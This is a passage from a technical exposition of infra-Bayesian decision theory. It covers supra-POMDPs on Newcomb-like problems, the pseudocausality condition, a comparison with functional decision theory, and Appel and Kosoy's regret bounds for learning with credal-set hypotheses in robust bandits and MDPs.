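The infra-Bayesian update keeps the loss from the tails branch as an offset. After heads, a weight of ½ remains under each guess. The offset is 0 under the guess "pay", because the agent would have received the prize after tails, and 0.495 under the guess "refuse". Paying has a loss of 0.5 + 0 under the first guess and 0 + 0.495 under the second. Refusing has a loss of 0 under the first and 0.495 + 0.495 under the second. These four losses are the same as before the toss, so the agent still pays.

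An evidential agent that chose its whole policy before the first observation would also pay in counterfactual mugging and refuse in XOR blackmail, so this reply doesn't distinguish the model from every form of evidential reasoning. For these problems, the difference is in how the agent reaches its choice. The supra-POMDP expresses the dependence on the policy through states and actions, so the agent can decide one step at a time.

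Unlike an evidential agent, the agent also doesn't need a probability for its own choice. Suppose going right is worth 0.5 and going left is worth 0.4, but a cosmic ray may flip an agent's decision and damage the agent, which makes either direction worth 0. If an evidential agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it will go left, and believes that it would go right only because of a cosmic ray, it gives going right an expected value of 0. It therefore goes left, which confirms its prediction.

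An infra-Bayesian agent can leave its intended direction open and assign a probability of 0.001 only to the cosmic ray. If it evaluates each direction by removing the cases in which it goes the other way, and counts the removed mass as a reward of 1, the values are:

| | Intention "left" | Intention "right" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left | 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006 | 0 + 0.999 = 0.999 | 0.4006 |
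| Goes right | 0 + 0.999 = 0.999 | 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005 | 0.5005 |

The agent therefore goes right. This result depends on how the hypothesis describes the choice. If the agent's only hypothesis were the evidential agent's single distribution, going right would have a value of 0.999 simply because the agent considered it unlikely. The same rule could make an agent take a disastrous action because it was confident that it would not take it.

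The solutions to Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail likewise start from a hypothesis that already describes the predictor correctly. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls this analysis cheating, in a sense, and says the more interesting question is whether an agent with a broad prior can learn such a problem by facing it repeatedly.

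## When the representation recovers the best policy

The supra-POMDP does not detect wrong guesses about situations that never arise. Whether this matters depends on the problem, as two versions of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes show.

### Transparent boxes

In this variant, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher, the agent can see whether the large box contains a million dollars before it chooses. The small box still contains 1,000 dollars. A policy specifies a choice for each case, so there are four deterministic policies. The policy names below give the response to an empty large box first, then the response to a full one. For example, "one/two" takes only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full.

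In the empty-box version, a perfect predictor leaves the large box empty if and only if it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is one/two, which earns 1,001,000 dollars. An agent with this policy would get nothing if it found the large box empty, but the predictor always fills the box because it expects the agent to one-box in that case.

An agent that receives q dollars has a loss of 1 − q/1,001,000, which is 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, about 0.999 for $1,000, and 1 for $0. The table gives the expected loss for each policy and guess in the supra-POMDP, where an action that contradicts the guess removes all the mass on that path.

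| Agent's policy | Guess one/one | Guess one/two | Guess two/one or two/two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| one/two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| two/one | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| two/two | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Each policy's worst-case loss equals its loss against the actual predictor, so the model recovers the best policy. If the adversary guesses that a one/two agent would two-box on an empty box, it has to show the agent an empty box. The agent then one-boxes, which contradicts the guess, and the mass disappears.

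### How the adversary keeps the box empty

In the full-box version, the predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. The best policies are now one/one and two/one, which both earn a million dollars. The supra-POMDP gives a different answer:

| Agent's policy | Guess one/one or two/one | Guess one/two | Guess two/two | Worst case | Loss against the actual predictor |
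|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| one/two | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| two/one | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| two/two | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Suppose a two/one agent faces an adversary that guesses two/two. The guess implies an empty box, and the agent takes both boxes when it sees this, as the adversary guessed. The guess is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so the error is never tested. The adversary can therefore repeat this guess in every episode without losing any mass.

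In the model, two/one and two/two tie for the lowest worst-case loss. An agent that minimises this loss takes both boxes when the large one is empty, but has no reason to prefer taking one box or both when it is full. The agent earns $1,000,000 per episode if it chooses two/one, but only $1,000 if it chooses two/two, even though it has no regret according to its model.

The tie remains after the agent sees a full box. Under the guess two/two, a full box has probability zero, but the infra-Bayesian update keeps the loss of 0.999 from the empty branch as an offset, so the worst-case loss is still 0.999 whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes.

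A different choice of hidden states would not help either. Suppose some supra-POMDP correctly allows a two/two agent to find an empty box every time. The adversary's strategy that produces this result depends only on past states and actions. A two/one agent takes the same actions when the box is empty, so the same strategy keeps its box empty too. The same argument ruled out POMDPs for counterfactual mugging.

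### Pseudocausality

A condition called pseudocausality separates the problems where the model works from the full-box version. Its definition uses two sets of complete histories for each policy π:

- S(π) contains the histories that have positive probability when the agent follows π and the predictor responds to π.
- C(π) contains the histories in which every action agrees with π, whatever the observations.

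A Newcombian problem satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π* such that every policy π with S(π) ⊆ C(π*) is also optimal. In other words, every suboptimal policy has some chance of reaching a situation where it differs from π*.

Counterfactual mugging satisfies this condition. The optimal policy is to pay, and an agent that refuses reaches the history "heads, refuse" with probability ½. That history is not in C(pay), so it distinguishes the refusing policy from the optimal one.

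The full-box version has two optimal policies, two/one and one/one, and both fail the test. The policies two/two and one/two are not optimal. But a two/two agent's only possible history is "empty, two-box, 1,000 dollars", which is in C(two/one), and a one/two agent's only possible history is "empty, one-box, nothing", which is in C(one/one).

On AXRP, Kosoy described pseudocausality as a fairness condition under which the environment may not punish an agent for what it would do in situations that have probability zero. The condition allows the empty-box version, even though the best policy there depends on a situation that never arises, since the box is full only because the agent would leave with nothing if it were empty. An agent that wouldn't do so would find the box empty and act differently, so it would be punished for what it does in a situation it actually meets.

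Blackmail can have the same structure. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can start a program that will cost the agent $1 million unless the agent pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, so the threat always reaches an agent that would pay and never one that would refuse. The worse policy, paying, therefore reaches the situation where the two policies differ, and the supra-POMDP correctly favours refusing.

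### The optimality theorem

Suppose a Newcombian problem repeats forever, and the loss in episode k, counting from zero, has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ. Let L* be the lowest expected loss that any policy can achieve in one episode against the actual predictor. If the problem satisfies pseudocausality, then as γ tends to 1:

- the lowest worst-case loss in the supra-POMDP tends to L*;
- any family of policies, one for each γ, whose worst-case loss approaches the lowest possible in the supra-POMDP also has an actual loss that approaches L*.

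The proof compares what the adversary gains from a harmful wrong guess with the mass it loses.

1. The adversary can always guess correctly, so no policy's worst-case loss is lower than its actual loss. The lowest worst-case loss is therefore at least L*.
2. Now let the agent follow π* in every episode. Suppose the adversary guesses a policy g and no mass disappears. Every history that g can produce then agrees with π*, so g is optimal by pseudocausality and the loss is only L*. A guess that causes a higher loss must therefore lose some mass.
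3. There are finitely many policies to guess, so some number α < 1 bounds the share of mass that survives any such harmful guess. After m of them, at most αᵐ remains. Losses never exceed 1, so the total loss is at most αᵐ.
4. The m harmful episodes carry a total weight of at most 1 − γᵐ, and the others have a loss of at most L*. The total loss is therefore also at most 1 − γᵐ + γᵐL*.

The first bound is small when there are many harmful guesses, and a few harmful guesses have little weight when γ is close to 1. For example, with α = 0.99 and L* = 0.001, the two bounds together limit the loss to about 0.006 at γ = 0.99999 and about 0.0011 at γ = 0.9999999.

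The second part of the theorem follows from the first, because a policy's actual loss lies between L* and its worst-case loss. In the full-box version, step 2 fails because the guess two/two gives a two/one agent a loss of 0.999 without losing any mass, so α would have to be 1.

### Predictors that make mistakes

A small rate of predictor error can fix the failure. Suppose that in the full-box version, the predictor fills the large box with probability ε = 0.01 even when it expects the agent to two-box on a full box. A two/two agent now sometimes finds a full box and takes both boxes, which a two/one agent would never do. The problem therefore satisfies pseudocausality.

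If the adversary guesses two/two against a two/one agent, the box is empty with probability 0.99, and the agent has a loss of 0.999. With probability 0.01, the box is full and the agent one-boxes. That probability mass disappears and adds no loss, so the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.989. A two/two agent has the same expected loss, because it gets the maximum payoff, and so has no loss, when the box is full. The two policies still tie in a single episode.

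In two episodes, the same guesses leave a two/one agent with 0.99² of the mass and an average loss of 0.979, while a two/two agent still has 0.989. One-boxing on a full box is now strictly better. Over n episodes, an adversary that always guesses two/two causes a two/one agent an average loss of

0.99ⁿ × 0.999.

At n = 688, this falls below 0.001, which is the loss from one-boxing in front of a full box. From then on, the adversary would do better by always guessing correctly than by always guessing wrong.

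The adversary can also mix the two. Each wrong guess adds a high-loss episode but removes 1 per cent of the mass, including the losses it carried from other episodes. For 688 episodes, the most harmful plan has about 99 wrong guesses. The table gives the average losses.

| Episodes | two/two agent, worst case | two/one agent, all guesses wrong | two/one agent, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
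| 2 | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| 688 | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 0.989 | less than 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0.989 | less than 0.001 | 0.001 |

The set of optimal policies thus depends on the number of episodes. An agent that expects a single episode may choose either response to a full box, but one that expects several should one-box. The model's worst-case loss reaches the actual loss only after about 99,000 episodes, when even one wrong guess makes the adversary lose more than it gains.

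Rarer errors take longer to have this effect. With ε = 0.0001, an adversary that is always wrong does more harm for about 69,000 episodes than one that is always right. The predictor must also sometimes fill the box for an agent that would two-box. If its only error is to leave the box empty for an agent that would one-box, a two/two agent still never encounters a full box and the failure remains.

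### Adding noise on purpose

If the predictor makes no mistakes, the agent can add noise to its own actions. In Kosoy's version on AXRP, a biased coin occasionally reverses the agent's intended action. The adversary guesses the intended action before the coin toss, and the box is full if the guessed action, after any reversal by the coin, is one-boxing.

Suppose the agent intends to one-box on a full box and the adversary guesses that it intends to two-box. Occasionally, the coin reverses the guess, so the box is full. The same coin reverses the agent's intention, so the agent two-boxes and contradicts the prediction. A wrong guess now carries this risk, as it does with an error-prone predictor. If the coin reverses 1 per cent of actions, the agent finds an empty box in about 1 per cent of episodes, which costs it an average of roughly 10,000 dollars per episode.

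The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that random actions should not help an agent that never sees a full box. He is right if the predictor responds only to the agent's intention, because the box then stays empty however the coin lands. Random actions can help only if the predictor also foresees the result of the coin flip.

Another repair assigns an infinitesimal probability to situations that would otherwise have zero probability. Kosoy said this works but complicates the mathematics considerably. She found both repairs somewhat hacky, though she noted learning algorithms often need random exploration anyway.

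### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing when the agent sees a full box, even without noise. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators computing the same sum. If we imagine one calculator showing a different answer, we should imagine the other showing it too.

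Causal decision theory varies only what the physical action causes. Functional decision theory intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function for the current observation, and so changes everything that depends on that output, including accurate predictions of it.

Suppose the predictor in the full-box version is right 99 per cent of the time, and the agent would two-box on an empty box. When the agent sees a full box, functional decision theory compares these expected payoffs:

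- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.

Causal and evidential decision theory both treat the full box as given, so they recommend two-boxing, which yields 1,001,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000. Agents that follow either theory therefore usually find the box empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that most people who consider this problem think two-boxing is rational. They reply that an evidential agent would pay to wear a blindfold, since it ends up poorer if it sees what is in the box. They also point out that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people have the opposite intuition. In Parfit's problem, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and takes it to the city only if she predicts that it will pay her 1,000 dollars on arrival. Reaching the city corresponds to finding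 a full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the 1,000 dollars behind.

The table compares the theories' recommendations. Those of functional decision theory are also the best policies as judged in advance.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional | Supra-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
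| Blackmail by program | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Empty-box version, on seeing an empty box | Two-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Full-box version, on seeing a full box | Two-box | Two-box | One-box | Either |
| The same with 1 per cent errors, over many episodes | Two-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box |

The evidential entries for transparent boxes assume that the predictor has some chance of being wrong. If the predictor is perfect, one of the two actions has probability zero given what the agent sees, so conditioning on that action is undefined.

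Functional decision theory does best in this table, but it needs more information, including a graph of everything that depends on the output of the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call learning such a graph from observation perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The theory also requires working out what would follow from a logical impossibility, that a fixed function has a different output, and there is no general account of how to do this. The supra-POMDP avoids both difficulties because it refers only to states, actions and observations, so an agent can treat it as one hypothesis among many and test it against experience.

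### Is pseudocausality a reasonable requirement?

Every decision theory needs some restriction on the problems it should handle. No sensible theory would do well if a predictor rewarded only agents that choose whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, not on how it reaches its decisions. They concede that this definition is hard to make precise. For example, a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of one particular agent seems unfair to that agent, even though it responds only to behaviour.

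Pseudocausality is precise, but it excludes the full-box predictor problem, which is fair in their sense because the predictor responds only to what the agent would do with a full box. Kosoy was unsure whether pseudocausality is a good enough fairness condition.

One argument in its favour is that an agent can't learn about situations it never encounters. A two/two agent sees an empty box in every episode, just as it would if nobody ever filled the box. Trying random actions doesn't help if the predictor responds only to the intended policy, because the agent still never sees a full box on which to try one-boxing.

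However, this argument covers only agents that experiment with single actions. A learner that compares whole policies can find a best one in four episodes by committing to each of the four policies for one episode. It receives a million dollars for one/one, nothing for one/two, a million for two/one and 1,000 for two/two. The full-box version is therefore learnable, and its violation of pseudocausality reflects a limitation of the supra-POMDP rather than of learning in general.

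The limitation is mild when the problem repeats often and the predictor sometimes errs in the right direction. It is more serious when the agent has only one chance. Parfit's hitchhiker satisfies pseudocausality if the driver misjudges 1 per cent of the agents who would not pay. But the theorem concerns a long series of episodes, and an agent left in the desert has no further episodes. In a single episode, the supra-POMDP gives paying and not paying the same worst-case loss, even though an agent that would pay is far more likely to survive.

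## Regret bounds for hypotheses that are sets

The optimality theorem for supra-POMDPs assumes the agent already has the right hypothesis about the predictor. Appel and Kosoy study an agent that starts with a class of hypotheses and must act well whichever of them are true. They prove upper and lower bounds on the agent's maximin regret, which compares its reward with the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees.

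For a household robot, for example, fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the people around it, whose behaviour may depend on what the robot has done before. A hypothesis can therefore give a single distribution for the objects and a set of distributions for the people.

### The protocol

In each of T rounds, the agent picks an action a and receives an observation o. It knows the reward function r(a, o), which takes values between 0 and 1. As in the definition of maximin regret, a hypothesis M gives a credal set M(a) for each action. The hypothesis is true if the environment always draws the observation from some distribution in that set. The choice of distribution may depend on the past, so a lever that pays with probability at least 0.3 could pay often while the agent is testing it, then pay with probability only 0.3 once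 the agent relies on it.

Let v(M) be the reward per round that M guarantees. Suppose there are two levers that pay either 1 or nothing, and two hypotheses:

- **Loose:** lever 1 pays with probability 0.5, and lever 2 may pay with any probability.
- **Tight:** lever 1 pays with probability 0.5, and lever 2 pays with a probability of at least 0.6.

The loose hypothesis guarantees 0.5 per round and the tight one guarantees 0.6. Whenever the tight hypothesis is true, so is the loose one. An agent with low regret for both must average nearly 0.6 if lever 2 is reliable and nearly 0.5 if it is not, so it has to learn whether the lever is reliable.

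### Distance from a prediction to a set

To learn efficiently, the agent needs a measure of how quickly data would refute a hypothesis. For two distributions μ and ν, the squared Hellinger distance is

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σₒ √(μ(o) ν(o)).

The distance D is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if no observation is possible under both. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/D² observations. For example, payout probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a squared distance of about 0.02, so the agent needs about 50 pulls.

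For sets, Appel and Kosoy use an asymmetric version:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ ∈ Ψ of min over ν ∈ Φ of D(μ, ν).

The distance from Ψ to Φ is 0 whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. Suppose the agent predicts a payout probability of 0.4, and a hypothesis allows anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The distance from the prediction to the hypothesis is 0, because data that fit the prediction could never refute the hypothesis. The squared distance from the hypothesis to the prediction is about 0.0055, because the hypothesis also allows probabilities other than 0.4.

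### The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient

An agent should choose actions that either earn a good reward or help it rule out hypotheses. In 2021, Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient to measure how well an agent can do this when each hypothesis gives a single distribution per action. Appel and Kosoy adapt it to hypotheses that give a set of distributions per action.

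Let M̂ be the agent's current predictions, with predicted reward r̂(a) for action a. The agent picks a probability p(a) for each action, and an imaginary opponent then assigns a weight w(M) ≥ 0 to each hypothesis. The weights may add up to less than 1. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient is

min over p of max over w of Σ w(M) · [v(M) − Σ p(a) r̂(a)],

where the weights must satisfy

Σ w(M) · Σ p(a) D²(M̂(a) → M(a)) ≤ ε².

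The expression in square brackets is the shortfall, the difference between what M guarantees and what the agent expects to earn. The constraint limits the opponent to hypotheses that the agent's actions would be slow to refute. If the coefficient is small, the agent can act in a way that keeps the shortfall small under every hypothesis it can't yet rule out.

In the lever example, suppose the agent predicts that lever 1 pays with probability 0.5 and lever 2 with probability 0.4. If it pulls lever 2 with probability p, it expects to earn 0.5 − 0.1p. The shortfall is 0.1p under the loose hypothesis and 0.1 + 0.1p under the tight one. With weight w on the tight hypothesis and the rest on the loose one, the average shortfall is 0.1p + 0.1w. The loose hypothesis is at distance 0, so only the tight one counts toward the allowance, and w can be at most ε²/(0.0202p). The table shows the result for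 ε = 0.01.

| Probability of pulling lever 2 | Largest weight on the tight hypothesis | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.051 |
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.100 |

An agent that never pulls lever 2 can't refute the tight hypothesis, and one that always pulls it loses an expected 0.1 per round compared with lever 1. The best compromise is to pull lever 2 about 7 per cent of the time. For these predictions the coefficient is about 1.4ε.

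The coefficient is "fuzzy" because the weights can sum to less than 1. A hypothesis at twice the allowed squared distance can still get a weight of one half, so the coefficient also limits the shortfall under that hypothesis, though only half as strictly. The older version had a sharp cut-off and gave no limit beyond it. For a class of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy take the largest coefficient over all predictions. They prove that the result is the same whether the predictions are sets or single distributions, so the agent can make ordinary probabilistic predictions even though its hypotheses are sets.

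### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm, Estimations-to-Decisions (E2D), needs a separate estimator that supplies the predictions. Appel and Kosoy require two guarantees from it, each of which may fail with a small probability δ:

- **Accuracy.** For every true hypothesis M, the squared distances from the predictions to M add up to at most β over all rounds.
- **Limited optimism.** The predicted rewards exceed the true expected rewards by at most α in total.

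When hypotheses are sets of distributions, accurate predictions can stay too optimistic indefinitely, which can't happen when each hypothesis is a single distribution. For example, if a true hypothesis allows any reward of at least 0.7 and a lever always gives a reward of 0.8, an estimator can predict 0.9 forever without being inaccurate relative to that hypothesis.

E2D sets ε² = β/T and repeats four steps:

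1. The estimator predicts the observation for each action.
2. The agent finds the action probabilities p that attain the minimum in the fuzzy coefficient.
3. It draws an action from p and receives an observation.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose total squared distance from the predictions so far exceeds β.

The regret is then at most

2T · (fuzzy coefficient at ε) + α + 2Tδ.

The proof splits the regret in each round into the shortfall and the amount by which the agent overestimated its reward. The overestimates add up to at most α. Let d be the expected squared distance to a true hypothesis in a given round. If d is at most ε², the shortfall is at most the coefficient, so these rounds contribute at most T times the coefficient. If d is larger, the opponent can still give that hypothesis a weight of ε²/d, so the shortfall is at most d/ε² times the coefficient. The distances add up to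 at most β = Tε², so the rounds with larger d also contribute at most T times the coefficient, which gives the factor of 2. The last term covers the cases in which a guarantee fails.

### Prediction as a betting market

For a finite class of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy construct an estimator with both guarantees, the Robust Universal Estimator (RUE). It works like a betting market. Each of the N hypotheses has an imaginary bettor who starts with 1/(2N) of the total wealth, so together these bettors start with half. A pessimist, who bets that rewards will be lower than predicted, starts with most of the other half. A final bettor has a tiny share and always bets that all observations are equally likely, which keeps every predicted probability above zero.

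1. For each action a, the estimator considers every possible prediction μ. It multiplies each hypothesis bettor's wealth by 2D²(μ → M(a)) and the pessimist's wealth by η times the expected reward under μ, where η = √(ln 2/T). It treats the final bettor as a hypothesis that allows only the uniform distribution. It then chooses the μ with the lowest total.
2. After observation o, it multiplies the wealth of M's bettor by √(ν(o)/M̂(o)) + D²(M̂(a) → M(a)), where ν is the distribution in M(a) closest to the prediction.
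3. It multiplies the pessimist's wealth by 1 + η · (predicted reward − actual reward).

If the prediction lies in M(a), then ν equals the prediction and the bettor's wealth doesn't change. In the lever example, the prediction of 0.4 for lever 2 lies outside the tight hypothesis, whose closest distribution gives the lever a 0.6 probability of paying. Its bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.245 when the lever pays and by 0.837 when it doesn't. The bet is fair under the prediction, since the average factor is 0.4 × 1.245 + 0.6 × 0.837 = 1. If the true probability is 0.6, the bettor's wealth typically grows by about 6 per cent per pull.

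The bettors' total wealth stays at 1 because their gains and losses cancel exactly, whichever observation occurs. They cancel because, at the minimum of the sum in step 1, shifting a little probability towards any observation leaves the sum unchanged to first order. Since the total is fixed, a bettor can't keep profiting forever. With two hypotheses, the tight bettor starts with a quarter of the wealth and would own all of it after about 23 such pulls, so the prediction has to move towards 0.6 before then.

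The same argument limits optimism. Over a million rounds, η is about 0.0008. The pessimist started with almost half of the total wealth, but if the predictions were too high by 0.1 in every round, its wealth would double after about 8,300 rounds.

In general, Appel and Kosoy obtain

β = ln(2N/δ) and α = √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

For 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is 14.5 and α is about 5,400. If the coefficient for the class is 2ε, the regret bound is about 15,200 + 5,400 + 2,000 = 22,600, or 0.023 per round. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 0.7 to β.

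For an infinite class, the estimator first picks finitely many hypotheses so that every member of the class is close to one of them, then slightly enlarges the sets of each chosen hypothesis. If some member of the class is true, the enlarged version of a nearby hypothesis is also true, so RUE can run on the finite list.

### What the two bounds establish

The lower bound relies on environments that the agent can't tell apart. For the worst predictions M̂ and each hypothesis M that is hard to distinguish from them, the environment can use the distributions in M that are closest to M̂. If these are close enough, the agent behaves almost as it would if M̂ were true, so it loses about as much per round as the coefficient indicates.

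The table compares the bounds for three rates, leaving out logarithms and the estimator's error.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Value for a million rounds | Lower bound on regret | Value for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | 1,000 | None | – |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |

The bounds are too far apart to determine the best possible rate, but they can show whether a class is learnable, which Appel and Kosoy define as some algorithm having regret of order T^q for some q below 1. E2D achieves such regret if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a suitable estimator exists. No algorithm achieves it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

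This definition requires more than sublinear regret. If the coefficient shrinks like 1/ln(1/ε), the class is unlearnable under the definition, but the upper bound still grows more slowly than T. With β = 14.5, the coefficient contributes about 0.36 per round to the bound after a million rounds and 0.16 after a trillion.

### Robust linear bandits

A bound that depends on the number of actions is of little use when that number is very large. In an ordinary linear bandit, each action is a list of features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, so results from one action give information about others.

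*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) extended this idea to credal sets. Each action comes with a system of linear equations that the observation probabilities must satisfy, and the hypothesis determines the coefficients of those equations. For example, an equation might require observations 2 and 3 to be equally likely after a certain action without fixing their probability. In each round, the adversary may choose any distribution that satisfies the equations.

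Kosoy also distinguishes robust linear bandits from adversarial linear bandits, where the reward in each round must be a linear function of the action, but the function may change arbitrarily between rounds. The agent aims for low maximin regret in the robust setting and low external regret in the adversarial one.

Let Z be the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W the dimension of the space in which the equations hold. Up to logarithms, the regret bound in the thesis is

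Z² · (1/s + 1) · R · √(WT).

The number s measures the angle between the set of allowed distributions and the boundary of the set of all distributions, and R measures how sensitive the equations are to small changes. Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor Z² to Z, which makes the bound 20 times smaller when Z = 20. Regret in ordinary linear bandits also grows in proportion to the dimension. Neither bound depends on the number of actions or observations.

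These results bound the number of rounds the agent needs, but not its computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points to a related setting, smoothed online learning, in which computation is easier. There, the adversary may use only distributions that don't concentrate too much probability on any outcome. These distributions form a credal set, and an agent that can call an optimisation oracle for its hypotheses can learn efficiently. However, that agent knows the credal set in advance, and an agent in a robust bandit has to discover it.

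### Robust Markov decision processes

In a robust MDP, each state and action has a credal set of distributions over the reward and the next state. Researchers usually assume the agent trains in a simulation, and model the difference between the simulation and the real world as a ball of distributions around the simulated transitions. Appel and Kosoy instead let the agent learn directly from an environment that may choose any distribution in the credal sets, and they do not restrict the sets' shape.

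Each episode has H steps, and there are S states, which the agent can see, with A actions per state. An episode counts as one round of the protocol. The agent's "action" is its policy for the episode, and its "observation" is everything that happens during the episode. Another assumption is that the environment could always behave so that the remaining reward in an episode is at most 1 on average.

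The main obstacle is that the class of all such MDPs is too rich for the estimator. Appel and Kosoy avoid this by using simpler hypotheses that specify one recommended action for each state and step. Such a hypothesis requires only that, after the recommended action, the immediate reward plus a number assigned to the next state is at least some constant on average. It doesn't constrain the consequences of other actions. Every robust MDP in the original class has such a substitute that is true whenever the original is, and low regret under the substitute implies low regret under the original.

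With a modified measure of distance, the coefficient is at most 2ε√(2(HSA + 1)), and the total inaccuracy β is of order HS² up to logarithms. Substituting ε = √(β/T) gives regret of order

T · √(HSA) · √(HS²/T) = H√(S³AT)

over T episodes, again up to logarithms.

The earlier bound by Tian and colleagues was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). One factor of H comes from their reward scale, on which an episode can be worth up to H. On the same scale as the new bound, theirs is of order H(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are equal when

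T = S⁷A.

With three states and two actions, the new bound becomes lower than the older one after about 4,400 episodes. With ten states and four actions, this takes 40 million episodes, and even after 4 billion the new bound is only about half the older one.

The algorithm by Tian and colleagues is also computationally efficient, while the new one is not. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can have regret of order √T with a polynomial dependence on H, S and A. They mention an efficient algorithm by Xie and colleagues with regret of order √T, but it requires the agent to see the opponent's actions. In the robot example, the robot would have to observe which probability distribution a person's behaviour came from.

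### Application to Newcombian problems

Both applications are ordinary decision problems, but the protocol's definitions also cover Newcombian problems that repeat in independent episodes. An "action" is again a complete policy π, and M(π) contains the distribution over observations that results when the predictor responds to π. If each M(π) contains only one distribution, the guaranteed reward is the value of the best policy, so maximin regret equals policy regret. This includes the full-box version of Newcomb's problem, because the hypothesis takes the whole policy as input.

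Sets are useful when the agent knows only part of the predictor's behaviour. In counterfactual mugging, a hypothesis might contain every environment in which an agent that would pay receives the prize after tails with a probability of at least 0.9, however the predictor treats other agents. Paying then guarantees an average of ½ × (−100) + ½ × 0.9 × 10,000 = 4,450 dollars per episode. If the hypothesis is true, a learner with low regret for it must average nearly that much, even if the learner never finds out how the predictor treats agents that refuse.

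E2D draws its policy at random, so these hypotheses are true only if the predictor responds to the policy the agent has drawn. If the predictor knows only the probabilities, the agent can treat each probability as a separate action, as with UCB. It must then commit to one of these actions instead of drawing among them.

Having too many policies remains a difficulty under these bounds. In the secret-policy problem, suppose there are K policies and one hypothesis for each possible secret. If the agent predicts no reward for any policy, the best it can do is try all of them with equal probability. Each hypothesis then has an expected squared distance of only 1/K, so the coefficient is the smaller of Kε² and 1. With 2¹²¹ policies, the regret bound exceeds the total possible reward until well over 2¹²¹ episodes have passed. If the hypotheses include only 1,000 candidates for the secret policy,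 the agent can try them all in 1,000 episodes. The number of ways the predictor might respond therefore matters more than the number of policies.

Supra-POMDPs were meant to avoid listing policies by letting the agent decide one step at a time. The bound for robust MDPs doesn't apply to them, because the agent can't see the predictor's guess and a wrong guess makes probability mass disappear. One could replace the missing mass with an extra observation that gives the maximum reward. In the episodic protocol, this would affect only the current episode, but the optimality theorem for pseudocausal problems relies on lost mass staying lost in all later episodes.

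The bound would be weak even without these obstacles. The supra-POMDP for two actions, two observations and a horizon of three has 1,920 states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound H√(S³AT) becomes informative, meaning smaller than the number of episodes, only after about 130 billion episodes. The bound for UCB with one arm for each of the 128 policies becomes informative after about 45,000.

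No published theorem appears to give a regret rate for supra-POMDPs. A learnability theorem covers supra-POMDPs with finitely many states and no missing mass, but it doesn't give a rate. It requires that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever the adversary does. The model of a Newcombian problem fails this condition too, because its states include the adversary's guess, and the agent can't force a particular guess.

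### How much low regret guarantees

A more general criticism is that an agent can have low regret for every hypothesis in its class and still behave badly in an environment that the class describes poorly. Suppose the agent incurs a loss of 10 when it observes 1 and no loss when it observes 0. Action Y adds a loss of 1, action X adds none, and neither action affects the observations. Consider a policy that plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to X forever once the pattern breaks.

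If every hypothesis is an ordinary bandit, this policy has almost no regret. Ten repetitions of the pattern have a probability of at most one in a million, so the agent soon switches to X. But in an environment that actually alternates, the policy loses 1 in every round.

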